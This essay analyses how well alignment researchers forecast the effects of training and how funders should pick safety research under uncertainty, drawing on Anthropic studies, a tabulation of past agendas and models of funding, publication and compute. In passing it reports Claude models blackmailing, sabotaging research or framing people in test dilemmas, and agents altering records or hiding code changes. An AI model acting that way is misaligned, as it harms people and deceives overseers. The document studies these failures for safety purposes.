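Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they have to forecast how training in some situations will affect its behaviour in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes several such forecasts at Anthropic. Researchers there wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model could reach its goal by sabotaging research, blackmailing someone or framing them for a crime.

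Researchers first took what they call the obvious step of training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. To their surprise, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

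A less similar set of examples, in which the assistant advised a user who faced the dilemma instead of facing it itself, matched the best earlier result with 3 million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of about 85 million. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

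The researchers expected some of their results. They expected training on documents about the constitution to help, and they gave reasons. They found that documents and stories together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But they published their expectations along with the results, so readers can't tell which expectations they had written down beforehand.

The same study shows why good test results can mislead. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike the training examples. A later study on Anthropic's research blog found new problems in simulated workplaces, such as agents altering records or hiding a code change.

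Other developers and researchers have had similar surprises:

- Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, tried to remove unwanted traits from Google's Gemini by deleting the training examples that showed them. This worked surprisingly poorly. For blackmail and for confusion about dates, there were small sets of prompts whose deletion changed nothing, yet the trait disappeared if a different model wrote the answers.
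- Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical alignment training and got different values, because the models had earlier read different documents about how they should behave.
- Chen and colleagues had AI agents invent training methods for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out test, in audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

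The work by Chen and colleagues seems to conflict with a December 2026 note, *Interpretability team priorities update*, in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He says that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be true because Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public tests, so their agents could try many methods and keep the best. No comparable test exists for shaping a model's general character. The researchers at Anthropic also made progress by trying many variants of their data, which suggests that they found it easier to measure how training generalizes than to predict it.

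### Scoring the forecasts

No systematic survey seems to have asked alignment researchers what they once expected of their agendas and compared the answers with the outcomes. Hobbhahn and Chan collected a handful of opinions on one question. Delaney and colleagues made tentative predictions about companies' incentives, and one already looks doubtful. In 2024 they did not expect AI companies to become much more interested in model organisms of deception and similar faults. By late 2025, Google DeepMind listed better model organisms among the field's main changes, and Anthropic had published prominent work using them. A funder who relied on the prediction may have paid for research that companies would have done anyway.

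The table therefore uses the individual histories, with one forecast for each agenda. An agenda gets a "yes" under "result" if the work succeeded or failed contrary to the forecast, under "use" if people mainly applied the work to something the forecast left out, and under "sign" if its net effect on safety was the opposite of the forecast.

| Agenda | Forecast | Outcome | Result | Use | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
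| RLHF | A language version by mid-2018 | Late by a factor of about 2.5 | Yes | No | Cannot be scored |
| Sparse autoencoders | Classifiers built on them will cope better with new inputs (2024) | They coped worse | Yes | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Step-by-step checking | It beats checking answers, and developers will adopt it (2023) | R1 mostly used checks of final answers | Yes | No | Cannot be scored |
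| Debate | It will help people judge questions they can't settle alone (2018) | Mixed results | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Scaling laws | Larger models will keep improving predictably (2020) | They did | No | No | Cannot be scored |
| Capability tests | GPQA will allow experiments on oversight (2023) | It did, but developers mainly used it to compare models | No | Yes | Cannot be scored |
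| Alignment training | Good examples will prevent similar misbehaviour (before 2026) | Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15% | Yes | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |

Of the six agendas with a result that can be scored, four (67%) surprised the people who made the forecast, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 30% to 90%. Six agendas are too few to rule out a true rate of 40%, which would produce four or more surprises in a random six about 18% of the time, or 85%, which would produce four or fewer about 22% of the time. For use, one result out of four was a surprise, with an interval of about 5% to 70%.

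The sign column contains no verdicts, although it is the most important column for differential technological development, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the research. The same is true of RLHF.

The count also depends on how the scorer reads each forecast. Step-by-step checking won the experiment that OpenAI reported, so a lenient scorer could change its "yes" to "no", leaving three surprises out of six. A strict scorer could count the mistake about model size and data as a surprise for scaling laws, making five. The intervals for three and five surprises together range from 19% to 97%. Scorers have this much freedom mostly because some forecasts are vague. A statement that some method "could help" fits almost any outcome. If researchers are vaguest where they are least sure, leaving such forecasts out makes the field look more predictable than it is.

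Famous cases probably bias the count the other way, toward surprises. Suppose that 20 out of 100 agendas end in a surprise, and that people write histories of half of the surprising ones but only a tenth of the others. Someone counting the histories would find ten surprising agendas and eight unsurprising ones, a surprise rate of 56% instead of 20%. However, some surprises may leave no history at all, such as when founders quietly drop an agenda they had high hopes for. The medical studies avoided this problem by choosing their projects before looking at the outcomes, which nobody has done for alignment.

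The cases aren't independent either. Christiano and Amodei worked on both RLHF and debate, and most of the rest comes from three companies, so one small group's habitual optimism could explain several of the surprises. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take a random sample of about 85 agendas. Delaney and colleagues divided the whole field into 11 approaches, so a precise estimate would require scoring individual projects.

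## Choosing research when forecasts are weak

The record of alignment agendas is too short to give a useful estimate of how often their results surprise people, but funders still have to choose. A longer record would help, but two writers on technology gave reasons to think that no number of past cases will make good forecasts possible.

### Two arguments that forecasting must fail

Most attempts at innovation fail, but *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, by the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg, focuses on successful inventions whose effects nobody foresaw. His main example is the laser. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, at first refused to patent it because light had never been important in communications. Lasers later made it possible to send telephone calls through optical fibres. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations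 at once, while the first fibre-optic one, installed in 1988, could carry 40,000.

The lawyers would have needed to foresee a second invention, because the optical fibre of the early 1960s was too primitive for telephone calls. Rosenberg generalises that an invention's impact often depends on another invention, which may not exist yet. New inventions also tend to be crude. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences dismissed gas turbines for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, and within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Rosenberg thought "ignorance" was often a better word than "uncertainty", because decision-makers lack even roughly informative probabilities.

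RLHF fits this pattern because its commercial value depended on language models far larger than any that existed in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used it to train simulated robots.

Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal. He deliberately chose some of the most important innovations of the twentieth century, which are probably the ones that most exceeded expectations. In a comment published with the essay, the economic historian Joel Mokyr agreed that technology is unpredictable but thought some negative predictions were possible, such as that a 300-pound insect would not survive. A safety funder also doesn't need to predict every use, because a forecast can miss most of the uses and still be right about whether the research helps or harms on balance. A funder who expects dangerous AI within a decade can ignore uses that would take 25 years to develop. However, AI researchers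 may produce as many unforeseen complementary inventions in five years as telephone engineers did in 25.

David Collingridge argued in his 1980 book that while a technology is new, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control is "costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the loss of control to people and institutions having adjusted to the technology, and to groups with an interest in keeping it.

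A published training method is an extreme case, because nobody can withdraw it. But after researchers get a result and before they publish it, they know more than they did when they proposed the work, and they can still keep the method private. A funder who accepts Collingridge's argument should therefore try to learn as much as possible during that period.

Collingridge thought some control was still possible. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several options open and choosing technologies that perform tolerably even when people have made mistakes about them. There is also a case for collecting base rates because, according to Genus and Stirling, a class of similar decisions may provide the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes, even when nobody yet understands the particular technology.

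### Sorting technologies by their effect on risk

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, ask a coarser question, which is whether a technology increases or reduces a specific risk. They suggest delaying technologies that increase it and speeding up three kinds that reduce it:

- Safety technologies make a risky technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a power station that burns fossil fuel.
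- Defensive technologies protect people from the harm, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
- Substitute technologies do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do.

They say this requires people to anticipate effects and influence the timing of technologies, and that both are "sometimes viable". Classifying carbon capture does seem to take little foresight, because a forecaster doesn't need to know which companies will buy it or what else they will do with it.

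In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that partly draws on the same work, Anders Sandberg gives reasons to care about the order of inventions even if people eventually invent everything possible. For instance, if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Sandberg also points out that people can sometimes see which inventions depend on others. In 1714 Emanuel Swedenborg observed that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need an engine with enough force for its weight.

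Alignment research is harder to sort into broad categories. A method like RLHF counts as a safety technology because it changes how a risky system behaves, but the same change makes the system easier to sell. Christiano and Habryka would probably both have called RLHF a safety technology, but they disagreed about whether it did more harm than good. Broad categories work better for protection that is separate from the model, such as vaccines or security for the computers that store the model.

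In *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), Oliver Guest, Michael Aird and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describe four problems that could make support for alignment increase large-scale risks from AI. They advise governments and other public-interest bodies to specifically support alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse, since alignment also has commercial value.

Another approach sorts AI capabilities instead of research. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* calls the ability to do AI research the most worrying capability, because AI progress could become extremely fast once AI systems do all the research. It proposes that only an international project carry out training runs that both exceed a computing threshold and aim at such dangerous capabilities. Governments would also use grants and prizes to encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis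 and negotiating treaties.

The proposal doesn't require forecasting where each research project will lead, but someone has to draw the line around AI research ability, and a commenter doubted that anyone could draw a clear one. Forethought compares the problem to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law specifies every form of it. It also concedes that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things. In *TasteVal*, leading models chose machine-learning experiments about as well as the best human experts, which makes the line harder to draw.

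### What a weak forecast is worth

A forecast doesn't have to be good to be useful. Suppose a funder can support one of two agendas, one worth +10 and the other −10. If the funder picks the right one with probability a, the average yield is

10a − 10(1 − a) = 20a − 10

The table uses the accuracy of Wen and colleagues' trained model on difficult pairs of ideas (64%) and on their full test (77%). The last column shows the yield if the harmful agenda is worth −20.

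| Chance of picking the good agenda | Yield if the bad one is worth −10 | Yield if the bad one is worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −5 |
| 64% | +2.8 | −0.8 |
| 77% | +5.4 | +3.1 |

Choosing between a good agenda and a bad one is better than funding neither only if the funder's chance of picking the good one is greater than L/(G + L), where G is the gain from the good agenda and L is the loss from the bad one. The funder therefore needs to be right more than half the time when the gain and loss are equal, and more than two-thirds of the time when the loss is twice the gain.

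These accuracies are probably too high, since the model predicted which idea would score higher on benchmarks. Nobody has measured how often people correctly predict whether an agenda will do more good than harm. If their accuracy is 55%, following the forecast is worth +1 in the first case and is much worse than funding neither in the second.

### Portfolios, stages and restricted publication

Rosenberg advised governments to deliberately diversify their research and avoid committing early to large projects. An essay from BBVA OpenMind points out that expecting unanticipated benefits gives little guidance on how to divide a budget among fields. Diversification also helps a safety funder less than it helps a government. A government that backs ten energy technologies can use the best one and lose only the money spent on the others, but a harmful AI method stays in use after its funder stops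 supporting it.

For example, suppose each of ten agendas independently has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Funding one yields +2 on average, with a 40% chance of net harm. Funding all ten at a tenth of the scale also yields +2 on average, if effects are proportional to funding, but the chance of net harm falls to about 17%. It would fall less if the agendas tended to do harm for the same reason, such as making chatbots more profitable.

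Spreading money across research agendas also doesn't help when each agenda is more likely to do harm than good. If each has a 40% chance of being good, funding one has a 60% chance of doing net harm, and splitting the same money among a hundred raises that chance to about 97%.

Isenson recommended having several independent funders because experts often fail to recognise good work. But Sandberg notes that a large group will always contain some outliers, and for harmful research one outlier can be enough to cause harm. If five independent funders each have a 20% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one will fund it is 67%. Having several independent funders therefore makes more sense for research that might be useless than for research that might be dangerous.

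Staged funding addresses the uncertainty more directly. Suppose the funder choosing between the +10 and −10 agendas is right 60% of the time, for an expected yield of 2. A trial that costs 2 and raises accuracy to 85% would increase the expected yield to 7, or 5 after subtracting the cost of the trial. Because the extra accuracy adds 5 to the expected yield, the trial is worthwhile if it costs less than 5.

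This assumes that the trial does no harm. If the trial costs 2, the funder does better to skip it when its expected harm is more than 3, or 30% of the bad agenda's full harm. A small trial could easily cause that much harm if it demonstrated a striking capability gain and the researchers published it. The trial has to measure any capability gain as well as whether the method works.

Restricted publication can reduce the harm from a weak forecast. In a hypothetical case, sharing a method only with selected safety teams would keep 60% of the benefit of a good agenda and allow 20% of the harm of a bad one.

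| Chance of picking the good agenda | Yield with open publication | Yield with restricted publication |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +2.0 |
| 64% | +2.8 | +3.1 |
| 77% | +5.4 | +4.2 |
| 85% | +7.0 | +4.8 |

On these numbers, restriction is better than open publication when the funder's accuracy is below two-thirds and worse when it is above, so the case for secrecy is strongest when people know least about a method.

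The comparison depends on secrecy preventing more harm than good, which is far from certain in alignment. The companies that most need a safety method are often the ones that would use it to build more capable models. If restricting a method leaves 60% of both its benefit and its harm, every yield, positive or negative, shrinks by 40%. Outside researchers also can't find mistakes in a method they haven't seen.

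The history in Sandberg's chapter suggests that restrictions have to come early. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed because people could easily copy the code. Secrecy orders on American patents worked better at keeping inventions out of public use. But they also reduced follow-on invention and commercial use even after the government lifted them, so keeping a safety method secret might permanently reduce its benefit. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when few people want a technology and it needs large, visible facilities, as large training runs do but a clever training trick doesn't.

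### A model of dividing computing

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, takes a more formal approach. A regulator decides how a single laboratory divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers. The initial shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the laboratory takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The chance of catastrophe per month is

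λ = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from operating a system at its current capability, k is the risk from each further step in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves all later risk. Slower capability progress gives S more time to grow but also exposes people to h for longer.

At the initial shares, the total chance of catastrophe is 75%. This figure comes from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan doesn't present it as an estimate. The regulator may take away at most 11.5% of the service customers would have received during the 18 months. Taking computing from customers to raise the safety share to 14.8% reduces the chance of catastrophe to 57.7%. Doing most of the safety research early reduces it to 51.0% with the same loss of service to customers, because knowledge gained early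 protects against more of the later risk.

In Gan's main case, the computing should come from customers rather than capability research, because delaying the finished system would harm customers more than losing the computing would. The answer reverses if capability research already takes more than about 64% of total computing. At least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, according to its accounts. In Gan's model, that favours slowing capability research, but the 73% also includes free users and some safety work.

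Gan then considers a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. There are 13 possibilities, which differ in matters such as how productive safety research is and whether it also advances capability. For each, Gan calculates how much the regulator's ignorance raises the chance of catastrophe. The increase is at most 0.28 percentage points in the ten cases without a capability spillover. In the main setting, it is 5.9 points in the worst case with a spillover. Learning whether there is a spillover would eliminate that 5.9-point increase, but learning whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't reduce it at all.

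This supports spending money to measure capability gains. In Gan's model, though, spillovers are a reason to do more safety research rather than less. A unit of computing spent on safety research advances capability a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.5% therefore speeds up capability research by only about 2%, and the laboratory finishes about six days early. Because customers get the finished system sooner, the regulator can take more computing from them for safety. The loss arises when the regulator doesn't know about the spillover and does too little safety research.

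That conclusion assumes that the danger ends once the laboratory reaches its goal and that no rival uses the ideas its safety researchers discover. Many safety funders would reject these assumptions. A funder who worries mainly about rivals should conclude from the model only that knowing the size of the spillover can matter more than knowing how productive the safety research is.

### Which research AI will speed up first

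AI systems now do part of the research themselves, so a funder also has to forecast which kinds of research AI will speed up. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about the long-term future of AI, uses the term "safety tax" for the amount people must invest in safety to stay safe at a given level of capability. Automating capability research faster than safety research raises the tax, and the reverse lowers it. For most other technologies, the tax doesn't depend on how well the technology itself can do research.

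He expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman. Earlier systems would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and researchers would have a mature theory of how to make AI safe by the time much stronger systems exist. In between, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and still poor at others. He is not very confident in this prediction, which depends on AI getting better at reasoning about questions that nobody can test directly. If he is right, funders should favour work that will be useful in that middle period, including ways for companies and governments to coordinate.

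Jan Wehner, a safety researcher, has made a more detailed forecast of which research areas AI will first make ten times faster. He scored five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining his own ratings with those of three language models, and took a weighted average for each area. A higher score means an area is easier to speed up. Capability research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Tools that help AI agents carry out tasks scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04.

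Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it is sensitive to the weights. In his published ratings, the biggest advantage of safety research is that it relies more on labour than on computing, and automation supplies labour. He would have to raise the weight on that factor from 2.5 to about 5.4 to make the average ratings for safety and capability research equal. But removing only the factor for quality of feedback almost eliminates the gap, leaving 6.0 for capability research and 5.9 for safety research.

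His forecast therefore rests mainly on the claim that capability researchers can tell more easily than safety researchers whether their work has succeeded. The results of Chen and colleagues and *TasteVal* support this claim, because AI systems in both studies did well when they had a clear score to improve. Funders could respond by paying for better safety tests. These would help automated safety research, though developers might also optimise for the tests without making models safer.

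### Should safety researchers make AI better at alignment research?

In 2026 researchers argued publicly about whether to deliberately speed up particular capabilities. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny want AI to get better at the messy conceptual questions in alignment before it becomes much more capable in general, because handing safety research to a less capable system would be safer. Wei Dai has suggested improving AI's strategic judgement, partly so that it could help arrange a pause in AI development. Greenblatt and Stastny assume that alignment research will depend on help from AI systems. *Against racing to AGI* gives this dependence as one reason why some people think safety progress requires frontier progress.

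A critic of these proposals replied that alignment and capability research have the same bottlenecks. AI systems reason poorly about vague questions and about tasks where nobody can check the answer, and fixing those weaknesses would also help people design better models. The critic's main example was asking a model to think step by step, which looked like a harmless way to get better answers but helped lead to the reasoning models that drove much of the progress that followed. Faster progress would also leave less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as passing laws. The critic doubted that AI's lack of skill was the main obstacle, since people would still have to trust the system that did the research.

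One researcher who builds training data for decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, thought this work would do little to improve AI capabilities more broadly. He compared it to teaching a model Ainu, a language with few living speakers. The model might learn to discuss ethics in Ainu without getting better at ethics. He understood from capability researchers that small-scale training on one kind of task typically doesn't improve a model much on others, though he said he was no expert. He also argued that AI companies already work so hard on models' ability to do AI research that outsiders would add little. He was more worried about skills that companies aren't trying to develop, such as finding flaws in the controls on an AI system.

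The two mostly disagree about how far training on one kind of reasoning improves another, which can be measured. The critic said they would change their mind if they saw successful examples of narrow improvement that didn't depend on a more general technique. Researchers could train a model on philosophical arguments and test it on both alignment questions and machine-learning problems. If only the alignment score rose, that would support giving the data to developers.

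A new training technique is riskier than a new dataset because a developer could apply the technique to other subjects. Collecting recorded discussions between philosophers therefore seems safer than inventing a general way to train models on questions without agreed answers.

### Ideas, computing and the order of use

The harm a leaked idea can do depends partly on what drives AI progress. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. He said Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders assumed. He still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find and test better algorithms.

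Kaplan's statement suggests that safety researchers should worry more about accelerating AI progress by publishing their methods than they would if bigger training runs accounted for nearly all of that progress. But fast algorithmic progress also makes each idea less important. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a method that makes training 10% more efficient equals about 19 days of ordinary progress, and most of that lead is temporary if another group would soon have found the method anyway. Most accidental discoveries in safety research would therefore do little to hasten dangerous AI, unless they opened a new line of capability research, as Habryka believes RLHF did, or came just before AI reached a dangerous level.

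Companies can also delay using a new model for capability research, which requires no forecast of where a line of research will lead. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. He also proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Wehner had earlier suggested that companies use a new model only for safety research for a month.

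The benefit depends on how much safety researchers use the model during the wait and how much it helps them. If it doubles their speed, in 14 days they can do what used to take 28. If it makes them ten times faster, they can do what used to take 140, while capability researchers using older models get only 14 days' work done. A fixed wait therefore becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research, but only if AI also speeds up safety work, and Wehner's forecast makes that doubtful.

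One company acting alone can delay dangerous AI only slightly. The AI Futures Project estimated that another of Anthropic's measures, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Waiting also requires the company to decide which uses count as capability research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as safety or capability research, so the company would have to classify the same ambiguous projects that funders struggle with, though it could see the results first.
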